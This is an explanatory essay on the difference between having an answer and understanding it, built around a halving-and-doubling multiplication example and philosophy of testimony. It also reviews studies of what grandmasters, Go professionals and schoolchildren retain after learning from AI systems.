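# Understanding and approximation: how a person who learns a model's answer differs from the model

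## What is the difference between having an answer and understanding it?

In the theory of knowledge, understanding means grasping why something is so, or how the parts of a subject depend on one another, as well as knowing the facts. Plato and Aristotle valued a similar state highly, but later philosophers wrote mostly about knowledge and returned to understanding only towards the end of the twentieth century. Since then, large language models, which produce text by calculating likely continuations, have made correct answers and working methods very easy to obtain. A person can use such an answer or method without any idea why it works. What does that person lack, and does the model that produced the answer have it?

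A small sum is enough to make the question concrete. 13 × 24 is 312, and there are very different ways of getting there.

Someone who has memorised "312" as the answer to 13 × 24, the way she might memorise a telephone number, can give it at once but can't answer 14 × 24.

Another person has learned to multiply by halving and doubling. To multiply 13 by 24, they write the two numbers at the top of two columns. They repeatedly halve the left number, dropping any remainder, and double the right number each time, writing the results in a new row, until the left number reaches 1. They then cross out every row with an even number on the left and add the numbers left in the right column.

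| Halve | Double | |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | keep |
| 6 | 48 | strike |
| 3 | 96 | keep |
| 1 | 192 | keep |

A rote procedure is one that a person can carry out correctly without knowing why it works. Suppose a man multiplies 13 by 24 by writing the numbers side by side, then repeatedly halving the first, ignoring remainders, and doubling the second until the first reaches 1. He crosses out every row where the first number is even and adds the numbers left in the second column: 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. He can multiply any two positive whole numbers this way as long as he can halve, double and add, even though nobody ever told him why he has to cross out the even rows.

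Someone else uses the same columns and knows why they work. She can explain that thirteen 24s are six 48s with one 24 left over. Six 48s are exactly three 96s, so that row adds nothing. Three 96s are one 192 with one 96 left over. Adding the leftovers to the final 192 gives 312. In other words, 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, and the odd rows pick out the 1, the 4 and the 8. If a friend suggests dividing by three and tripling instead, she can work out that this also works. The columns become 13, 4, 1 and 24, 72, 216, the remainder is 1 each time, and 24 + 72 + 216 is again 312. (A remainder of 2 would mean counting the row twice.) The rote calculator can't tell whether the friend's variation is sound, and could only try it on sums whose answers he already has.

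Finally, a language model receives "13 × 24 =" and prints "312". The number alone does not show which of these people, if any, the model resembles.

### Knowing and understanding

The memoriser knows *that* 13 × 24 is 312, assuming she got it from a reliable source. A person can easily gain this sort of knowledge without knowing much else about the subject. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), I can know that it is raining just by opening my eyes, while knowing next to nothing about why it rains or what rain is.

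The rote calculator knows *how* to multiply. Gilbert Ryle, who brought this distinction to prominence in 1949, held that knowing how does not reduce to knowing facts, partly because knowing how comes in degrees and knowing a fact does not. His opponents reply that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about some method, namely that it is a way to do that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an apparent counterexample. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, truly, that you could swim that way too. You believe it, but you still don't know how to swim. Defenders answer that you know the fact, but not in the practical form that knowing how requires. On either view, the rote calculator has a skill that the memoriser lacks, but neither can say why the answer is 312.

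Someone who understands why an answer is true, rather than just having the answer, grasps the reasons for it well enough to explain it and to reason about changed cases, such as tripling instead of doubling. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about exactly what it means, but roughly it means seeing how facts depend on one another. The dependence need not be causal, since nothing causes 13 × 24 to be 312. For this reason Stephen Grimm, a philosopher who once tied understanding to knowledge of causes, accepts a looser notion of dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates the point with why 2 × 2 = 4.

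*Understanding a subject* is broader still. A person who understands arithmetic sees that halving and doubling works much like ordinary long multiplication, except that it splits 13 into 1 + 4 + 8 instead of 10 + 3. She could also say how fractions would affect the method. There is no sharp line between knowing enough to understand a subject and not knowing enough.

Philosophers distinguish knowledge from understanding because a student can memorise many facts and understand very little, while it is hard to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything. Understanding may still be a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that it is, and that luck can spoil it in the way luck spoils knowledge. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, takes the opposite view about both understanding why and understanding a subject. Kareem Khalifa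 thinks that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial", the ones that scientists use whenever they test an explanation. These philosophers disagree about how to classify understanding, but someone who calculates by rote still lacks something that a person who understands the calculation has.

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, called the rote kind of understanding "rules without reasons". He described a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying as for whole numbers, and putting a point back so that the total number of decimal places stayed the same. The rule works for multiplication, but the boy also used it for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, where the answer is 8. Skemp did not think he was stupid, since he had extended what he knew and could not tell from it where the rule stopped working. This is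 an anecdote, not an experiment, but it shows why rote learning can go unnoticed through a whole page of correct answers.

Skemp also acknowledged the advantages of rules. They are easier to learn than the reasons behind them, and often quicker and more reliable to use, so even mathematicians who know the reasons use them. A student who only needs a page of right answers may get them faster by learning the rules than by understanding why they work.

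### How a language model comes to print "312"

A large language model is a neural network, in effect one very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token is turned into a list of numbers. Layer after layer of the network multiplies these lists by weights and mixes in information from the surrounding text, so that "bat" loses its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "13 × 24 =", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on the token or tokens that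 spell "312".

A language model's answers to multiplication problems come from training, not from a table that someone typed in. Training starts with useless weights, runs the network over an enormous quantity of text, and at each point adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Further training uses rewards. Human raters mark which outputs they prefer, and the procedure shifts the weights towards outputs of that kind. For "reasoning" models, developers also reward the network for producing intermediate text before its answer, which for 24 × 13 might include 24 × 10 and 24 × 3. After training, the weights are fixed. Prediction and reward both favour the right output however the network arrives at it, so the training method does not reveal whether the weights hold something like the memoriser's stored pair or something like a rule. Only examining the inside of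 the network can settle that. Keller and Eisenmann warn against arguing that a simple training goal must produce simple processing, since evolution's goals amount to little more than surviving and reproducing, yet they gave rise to territory and friendship.

### One word in several fields

Whether a model "understands" multiplication also depends on what the person asking means by the word. Skemp compared "understand" to a *faux ami*, a word that looks the same in French and English but has different meanings. In one of his examples, a pupil who has missed a lesson says he doesn't understand the area of a rectangle. The teacher tells him to multiply the length by the breadth, and he then gets every exercise right. He understands in his own sense of the word, and he would resent being told otherwise.

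Computer scientists have usually credited a system with understanding when it scores well on test questions. Cognitive scientists tend to ask for more. Mitchell and Krakauer, whom Keller and Eisenmann cite, describe understanding as causal knowledge about concepts. That definition is hard to apply to arithmetic, where there are no causes to know.

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues tried to sort out these uses. They describe two main kinds of account: "model-based" accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how things depend on one another, and "ability-based" accounts define it by what the system can do. ("Model" here means an internal picture of the subject matter, not a language model.) Either kind can also require a certain history, for instance that the system's states trace back to the things they concern, or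 conscious experience.

Their example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. Suppose LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right on a test and EQUATION only 76, because the formula ignores the air resistance that affected the measurements. Two scientists can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which program to rank higher. One who thinks understanding consists of scoring well on tests will choose LOOK-UP. One who treats scores only as evidence of what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

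Defenders of the ability-based account can reply well by asking for a time that the table leaves out, since EQUATION gives an answer and LOOK-UP has none. On this view, the test should be generalisation, which means being right on cases that were not among those learned from. But this test has a limit, because the rote calculator with his halving and doubling columns generalises perfectly to every pair of whole numbers and has no idea why the method works. New sums distinguish him from the memoriser, but one has to change the method or ask for a reason to distinguish him from the person who knows why it works.

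Any claim about understanding also has to specify which system it covers. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a trained network alone, the same network with tools, and a network together with a person. If a model sends 13 × 24 to a calculator program, the result, 312, is evidence about the calculator.

### What "approximation" can mean

People often say that a language model only approximates understanding. That could mean at least three things, and some of them could be true while others are false.

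In mathematics, to approximate a function is to give outputs close to the correct ones over some range of inputs. Keller and Eisenmann mention the well-known result that deep neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The result means that a suitable setting of the weights exists, not that training will find it or that the outputs will stay close outside the range. Closeness also depends on how it is measured. As answers to 13 × 24, 311 and 912 each have two of three digits right, but 311 is off by 1 and 912 is off by 600. By any measure, closeness is a property of answers. LOOK-UP approximates the real distances better than EQUATION does on the test described, but few people would conclude that a table understands falling bodies.

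Someone might instead mean partial understanding. A pupil who sees that six 48s must equal three 96s, but cannot say what becomes of the leftover 24 in the top row, has part of the reason. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats such cases as normal, and measures a person's understanding of a subject by how well she can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. The difficult cases are those where the part she has is false. Catherine Elgin's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is a child who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, they did not; humans and the other great apes share an ancestor. Elgin says the child still has some grasp of evolution. Jonathan Kvanvig, who requires the central beliefs to be true, has to say that she does not understand it at all.

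The remaining sense is outward imitation. Suppose the memoriser also learns the sentence "because 13 is 1 plus 4 plus 8" by heart. She now sounds like the person who knows why, until someone asks about dividing by three. Several famous thought experiments concern imitation that never fails in this way. Two examples are John Searle's room, where a person answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions, and Ned Block's machine built from look-up tables.

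Someone can give an exact answer without understanding it, as the memoriser does. The person who knows why can make a mistake in the final addition and say 302, but still understand. So the claim that a model "approximates understanding" may be true of its answers and false of everything else about it, and evidence that the claim is true in one sense is at most indirect evidence that it is true in another.

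### Two comparisons

A learner here is a person who takes an answer or a procedure from a model. If she copies down only "312", she has a single fact, while the process that produced it can answer many other sums, so the model is ahead in that respect. If she adopts the halving and doubling procedure, she can multiply any two whole numbers, perhaps more reliably than a network working without tools, and it is no longer obvious who is ahead.

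The other comparison is between a person who understands and both the learner and the model. We need it because ranking the learner against the model cannot show that either one understands. A model could hold much more than the learner who copies from it and still contain no understanding of why the even rows go.

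## Can a person come to understand by being told the answer?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down because of faulty wiring. His young son asks why, and Pritchard tells him. The boy believes his father but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks the boy does not understand why the house burned down, even though he can now repeat the correct answer.

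Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that people can gain knowledge by testimony, that is, by being told something, but rarely or never gain understanding that way. Federica Malfatti describes this as the standard view in recent work on the subject. If it is right, a learner who gets an answer from a model may be in much the same position as the boy. A more accurate model would not help her, because she could hear a correct reason and still not grasp it.

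### Why telling might not be enough

Linda Zagzebski takes the strict view that one person can't give another understanding. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2015) quotes her as writing that "the person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding". On her view, a good teacher can only set up the conditions in which understanding tends to arise. Part of her reason is that testimony comes in separate statements, whereas someone who understands a thing sees how its parts fit together, and may picture it as a map or a diagram. She also compares understanding to the mastery of a skill.

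For Kvanvig, too, understanding is grasping how pieces of information are connected. A speaker can't give someone that grasp just by stating the connections as well. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) discusses a passage in which Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of Plato, explains why. A pupil can learn from his teacher that certain lines make up a proof of a theorem. He has good grounds for believing this, so he knows it, but he may still fail to see how the lines are connected. When the teacher told him about the connection, he only learned one more fact.

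In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills describes more exactly what such a pupil lacks. On her view, a person who understands why something is so controls the link between the fact and its reason, so she can use it as well as report it. Hills lists six abilities, which Boyd reproduces. The table applies them to the rote calculator and to the woman who knows why halving and doubling works, using the fact that the row starting with 6 must be crossed out in 13 × 24.

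| Ability | The man who calculates by rote | The woman who knows why |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Perhaps, if someone offers one | Yes |
| Explain it in your own words | No, he can only cite the rule | Yes: six 48s are exactly three 96s, so there is nothing left over to add |
| Work out the fact from the reason | No, he crosses out the row because he learned to | Yes |
| Do the same in a similar case | No | Yes: when dividing by three, a row goes if its left number divides exactly |
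| Supply the reason, given the fact | No | Yes |
| Do the same in a similar case | No | Yes: she can say why some rows count twice when dividing by three |

Only the top row leaves much doubt. The man can halve, double and add, so he could probably follow an explanation. But by following it he would begin to know why the method works, and would no longer be a rote calculator.

The two people differ most clearly when the task changes. If each has to devise, without help, a way of multiplying that divides by three and triples, the man reasons by analogy. The old rule crosses out rows whose left number is divisible by two, so he crosses out rows whose left number is divisible by three. He tests this on 13 × 24, where he knows the answer, and correctly gets 312, but the rule fails on 14 × 24. His left column is then 14, 4, 1 and his right column is 24, 72, 216. None of the left numbers is divisible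 by three, so he adds all three rows and gets 312 again instead of 336.

The woman notices that 14 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so she has to count the top row twice: 48 + 72 + 216 = 336. The man could not have learned from his rule that the size of the remainder matters, because halving never leaves more than 1. His successful check on 13 only made him more confident.

Reid and Vempala (2025) make a similar division in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, which presents a five-level scale for how well a person or a language model understands an algorithm (a step-by-step method of computing something). The lower three levels require running the method on simple cases, showing the steps, and writing the method out in general form. A fixed script could do all of that, as Reid and Vempala point out, and so could the rote calculator. The fourth level requires explaining the method or finding an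 example with some special property, and the fifth requires reasoning about changes to the method or its inputs.

Euclid's algorithm uses repeated division to find the largest number that divides two others. One question is which number below 55 needs the most steps when paired with 55. A person with no insight could find the answer, 34, by trying all 54 candidates, so it helps that she must also explain how she chose her number.

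### When a few words are enough

Grimm once shared some of the doubts about whether understanding can be passed on, but he offers counterexamples. At Paddington Station in London, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross. According to Grimm, everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late. He also gives more ordinary cases, such as a person who asks why a dish is so spicy and understands why when she hears that the cook put jalapeños in it.

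Grimm argues that being told the answer can give a person understanding, even if only a little, just as someone who gives another person a mild case of flu has still given him the flu. The passengers have no idea what the illness was or how it held up the train, and the diner may know nothing about what jalapeños do to the tongue. But the passengers can now rule out a strike and a broken signal.

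Boyd says so few words are enough here because the passengers already know roughly how illness can delay a train, and the new fact fits with what they know. Once they have taken in the sentence, they do no further work. He calls this "easy" understanding, and what is easy varies from person to person. An experienced boxer who is told that she can beat a left-hander just as she beats a right-hander, except that she must counter the left hand, may understand how at once. A beginner who hears the same advice might have to spar first. Boyd does not claim that all understanding can be passed on this easily. Nobody comes to understand quantum mechanics from one conversation, because there is too much to connect.

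If the father in Pritchard's story had given the same answer to an electrician, she would have understood it. The boy lacked background, so his case can't show that telling never conveys understanding. The choice of words also matters. Malfatti argues that some pieces of testimony help people understand more than others do. The father could have said that a damaged wire got hot enough to set fire to the wood next to it. A child who knows that hot things can start fires could have gained some understanding from that.

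In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett doubts that the case separates knowing why from understanding why. Hazlett finds it natural for someone in the boy's position to say that he knows the wiring did it but doesn't really know why the house burned down. Hazlett also finds it natural for him to say that he understands why, namely the wiring, but doesn't get how the fire started. Hazlett complains that philosophers judge the boy's understanding by intuition and his knowledge by a theory. Hills thinks most people are happy to say "you know why but you don't understand why", and Hazlett reasonably replies that it would be interesting to test this. Whatever a test would show, the boy can't see how wiring leads to fire, and a learner who has only the answer is missing something similar.

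### The premise in dispute

Both sides accept that nobody can grasp a connection on someone else's behalf. The pessimists, as Hazlett calls those who hold the standard view, also need the premise that telling can't pass on anything that requires the hearer to do something for herself. The optimists reject this premise because it would rule out passing on knowledge too. To know what a speaker tells her, a hearer must speak the language, work out what he means, and decide whether to trust him, yet nobody concludes that knowledge can't be passed on by telling. In Grimm's example, a man tells a friend that phonemes can take variant allophones, and she learns this only if she already has some idea what phonemes and allophones are.

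Grimm illustrates the disagreement with a corkscrew. You give someone a corkscrew if you hand her a working one, but it is less clear that you do if you hand her a box of screws and levers. On the standard view, people receive knowledge whole from testimony but receive understanding in parts. Grimm thinks they always receive parts. The number of parts varies, and so does the recipient's skill at putting them together.

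The pessimists can still say that Hills's abilities differ from this sort of preparation. They may argue that knowing the language comes before knowledge, whereas being able to explain a thing and reason about similar cases is part of understanding it. Abilities also usually take practice, and as Hills says, hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook.

Hazlett disputes both steps. He argues that a person can explain climate change because she understands it, so the ability results from the understanding and is not part of it. He also thinks some abilities can be taught by telling. For example, the cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to test meat by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb. When the thumb lightly touches the index finger, the muscle feels like rare steak when pressed. Adding the middle finger makes it feel like medium rare, and so on. Anyone who hears this can test a steak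 at the first attempt. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, accepts that abilities are part of understanding why, but argues that they are the same kind of abilities that ordinary knowledge of facts involves. If so, they give no special reason to think understanding is harder to pass on than such knowledge.

The optimists have the stronger argument, provided they claim only that telling is *sometimes* enough. But the rote calculator can't manage any of the changed cases, so he gives no sign of understanding, whether Hills's abilities make up understanding or merely follow from it. He did gain know-how by being told. Grimm describes a novice cook who makes a passable chicken tikka masala by following someone's instructions, and who now knows how to make it. Adam Carter and Ted Poston deny that telling passes on anything new in such cases, arguing that the hearer only applies a general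 skill she already had. Grimm objects that for a novice this skill would have to be something as broad as following directions. If he is right, a learner can acquire a whole procedure just by being told it and still have no idea why any step is there.

### When the source is a model

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. A model is not a person, so on this definition its output is testimony only if it counts as the testimony of a person behind the model. It is hard to say who that would be, because the developers did not check the answer and the people who wrote the training text were not replying to this learner.

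Boyd assumes, for the sake of argument, that a speaker must have whatever the hearer gets from him. If so, a person could come to understand from a model why the even rows go only if the model understood it too. But Boyd also leaves room for Jennifer Lackey's account, in which hearers learn from a speaker's words, whatever the speaker's state of mind. Boyd sees no reason why understanding should not come from words as well.

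It seems that a person can come to understand by being told reasons she can check, even if the speaker doesn't understand them. Suppose a substitute teacher reads out a textbook's explanation of multiplying by halving and doubling without following it himself. A pupil who follows it learns why the even rows are crossed out. The teacher's ignorance does her no harm, because the explanation contains everything she needs. A model's printed explanation could help her in the same way, and she would not have to decide whether the model understands multiplication.

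The learner needs some reason to trust claims that she can't check. Hazlett divides a speaker's credibility into reliability, or how likely he is to believe the truth, and sincerity, or how likely he is to say what he believes. It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model, and reliability has to mean how often its outputs are true. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Boyd quotes, says that a hearer should watch a speaker for signs that he is untrustworthy. Hesitation can be such a sign in a person, but a model can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one. The learner has to rely on the model's track record, as she would with a thermometer, or check the answer some other way. Nor does anyone vouch for a particular answer as an expert stands behind her own advice, and the companies that offer these models usually warn users to check the output.

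How much this matters depends on the subject. Once a learner sees that six 48s equal three 96s, she no longer needs to trust whoever pointed it out. With the house fire, though, she may understand how wiring starts fires and still depend on her source for whether it started this one. If a model wrongly blames the wiring, she ends up with an explanation of something that never happened, and she may well feel that she understands. Hazlett describes a driver whose car lurches and strains until he realises, with an "a-ha", that the parking brake is on. Hazlett treats this feeling as a result of understanding, not as part of it. The driver could have had the same feeling about the brake, at least for a few minutes, if the fault had actually been in the engine.

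A language model has one advantage over a printed answer, which is that a learner can question it. Hazlett complains that philosophers picture testimony too simply, as one person asserting something and another believing it. People also explain things to each other by drawing comparisons, taking questions and dealing with objections, and the hearer can come to share the explainer's understanding through the whole exchange. A learner can ask a model why the row with 6 goes and the row with 3 stays, and if the reply assumes something she doesn't know, she can ask about that. On the optimists' account, a hearer without enough background needs this kind of help.

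### Does it matter that nobody understands the model?

Many of the models that scientists use give predictions without explanations, and even the people who built them can't say in detail how they arrive at those predictions. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding through such models is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing in the world it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

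She begins with a model whose workings are fully understood. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it describes how segregation *could* come about, through mild individual preferences and no institutional racism. Explaining why any real city is segregated also requires evidence that people there do move for such reasons. Researchers found some limited evidence of this many years later. Until then, neither studying the coins more closely nor knowing which programming language was used to run the model on a computer would have helped.

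Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

The *deep patient* model predicts illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, from medical records more accurately than its competitors. Yet it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors routinely screen so many people for diabetes that the frequency of tests doesn't help identify who will develop it. So the model may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the course of a disease.

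A network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs is in a better position. Dermatologists already know a good deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so a doctor can use the network's results to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its training pictures mostly showed white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin.)

The remaining network classifies people as gay or straight from their photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women at telling a gay face from a straight one. Its makers took this as support for a theory that sexual orientation comes from exposure to hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb, so despite its high score we can learn nothing from it about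 where sexual orientation comes from.

Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain why three equally opaque networks differ so much in what we can understand with them. But she adds that people must know roughly what a network responds to, for example from maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affected its output. Otherwise they might trust a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

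The comparison shows convincingly that a good score cannot replace evidence about the world. It is less convincing as a defence of opaque models. In the melanoma case, most of the doctor's understanding seems to come from dermatology, while the network provides a classification. If understanding requires explaining why something is so, and not just sorting cases better, the network has contributed rather little.

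Schelling's model is also an awkward comparison because Schelling put the mechanism in himself, so everybody knew which claim about real cities needed testing. Machine-learning models start from data and not from a theory or hypothesis, as Sullivan herself notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, her reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. To find out whether the patterns in the deep patient model reflect real causes, researchers first need to know what the patterns are, which requires learning something about the inside of the network. An opaque model's link to the world may therefore be harder to establish.

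Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also questions Sullivan's account, and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it. A curve fitted to past measurements is an example. If that comparison is right, more evidence for the link between a model and its target might show that a regularity is real without explaining why it holds. In later work, Sullivan still regards opacity as largely a matter of connecting the model to its target, but allows that when mistakes would have serious consequences, people should also demand to know more about how the model draws its inferences.

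Her central distinction between understanding a model and understanding a subject with its help is still useful for someone learning from a language model. A learner can find out from a model why halving and doubling works without knowing anything about the model's weights, just as a student can learn it from a teacher without knowing anything about the teacher's brain.

### What the learner has to add

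How much a learner must add to an answer depends on what came with it and on what she already understands. If all she has is "312", she needs both a method and a reason. If she has the halving and doubling procedure, she still needs the reason. If the model has also given the reason, she has to connect it with something she can already see for herself, here that halving one number and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged. Some people make that connection as they read the reason. Others have to work through several sums first, and hearing the reason again won't replace that work. If the answer is about the world, as with the fire, she also needs evidence that the reason given is the real one.

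She can test her understanding by solving a changed version of the problem without the model. If she instead asks the model for the tripling rule, and then for a rule that divides by five, it may well give both correctly. She will then have three procedures that work, but she will understand no better why she is crossing out rows.

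## What do people keep when they learn from a model?

The simplest way to find out what someone has learned from a model is to take the model away and set a new problem. Researchers have done roughly this with chess grandmasters, professional Go players, schoolchildren and paid volunteers. Some improved at skills they had spent their lives developing, while others did worse than people who had never used the model.

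### Teaching grandmasters without words

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search follows possible continuations many moves deep. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for chess ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

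Such ideas have no names, so the researchers had to look for them in the network's numbers. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves, because whatever separates two such strong players is unlikely to be elementary. For each position, the search gives a preferred line of play and some weaker ones. The network turns every position along a line into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Schut and colleagues looked for another list of numbers, a vector **v**, such that

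**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where **z**⁺ₜ is the internal state along the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ the state along a weaker one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. So **v** gives every position a score, and the preferred line has to score at least as high as the weaker one all the way along. (For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.) The researchers also kept the entries of **v** as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. They call a vector of this kind a concept.

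To find which candidates were useful for teaching, the researchers collected other positions that fitted the same vector. They used some of these to train a much earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished network on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, and then tested it on positions it had not seen. The earlier version learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

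The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 per cent. The test is a rather indirect measure of novelty, because a concept can be more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play even if some human has thought of it.

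The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
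|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the last player, which does not match the scores they give. Altogether, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

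The experiment tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The pupil network did have such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is better for the network than for people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves, but think this is less likely with grandmasters, who look for hidden ideas all the time. Still, a player who has just watched AlphaZero repeatedly pass up natural moves has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle, whatever the concept.

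### Could the players say what they had learned?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

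The odd move has a reason that a strong player can grasp, and the players' comments suggest that they often grasped such reasons. One explained that a quiet queen move in another puzzle kept out a knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance. Even after seeing the solutions, though, one player called an idea "hard to spot".

It is much less clear that anyone could say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concepts, but warn that their descriptions may miss a lot. Their best description of one was "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. The players had even less information, since they didn't know how the puzzles were grouped. They could give reasons for particular moves, but the published comments don't include a general principle that would explain why they did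 better on the new puzzles.

### Better moves in positions nobody could copy

Far more data exists for Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and within about a year other superhuman programs had appeared. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program from 2019, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

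The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Other researchers have since confirmed the rise. Professionals also began to depart from familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game, and did so more successfully. Before superhuman programs, such a departure left a player's chance of winning about 0.6 percentage points lower than a familiar move at the same stage would have. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points.

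A professional could improve in this way by memorising what the programs do, much as the memoriser learned "312". Shin and colleagues checked this by looking at moves that players could not have copied directly. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's, and when the researchers excluded these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players also chose better replies immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line, where someone relying on a memorised sequence ought to get stuck.

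The researchers ran a similar check on the new moves, because players might only have been repeating what they had seen a program do at home. They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if those games had come first. If players were copying, many of their new moves should no longer have counted as new, but the result hardly changed.

These checks make it unlikely that the professionals only memorised whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. Players have always learned standard sequences for a single corner of the board, and they can replay one in an otherwise new game. The study also compares play before and after an event, without a comparison group of professionals who had no access to the programs. Many players also train with programs like KataGo, which was used to evaluate their moves, so some of the improvement may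 be closer agreement with KataGo's evaluations, although those are very good.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that the gap between human and AI play in the first 50 moves narrowed only slightly when professionals could see AlphaGo's moves. It narrowed much more once open-source programs let them see how a program evaluated the alternatives. The natural explanation is that players learn little from seeing a move alone, and more when they can also see what would have happened otherwise. But the open-source programs also let players analyse their own games as often as they liked, and players had had more time to learn by then, so the timing alone can't separate these causes.

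### High marks in practice, low marks in the exam

Schoolchildren have much less knowledge than professionals to connect what they learn to. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in three grades of a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain chat window for the 2023 language model GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, in which the same model had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. A comparison group had only their notes and textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

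In practice, the GPT Base pupils scored 48 per cent higher than the comparison group and the GPT Tutor pupils 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent *lower* than the comparison group, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the comparison group. (These are percentages of the comparison group's score, not percentage points.)

The tutoring version therefore prevented most of the harm, but its pupils showed no gain in the exam despite scoring more than twice as high as the comparison group in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that GPT Base was helping too, although its pupils did worst in the exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" and, when they succeeded, did worse on their own.

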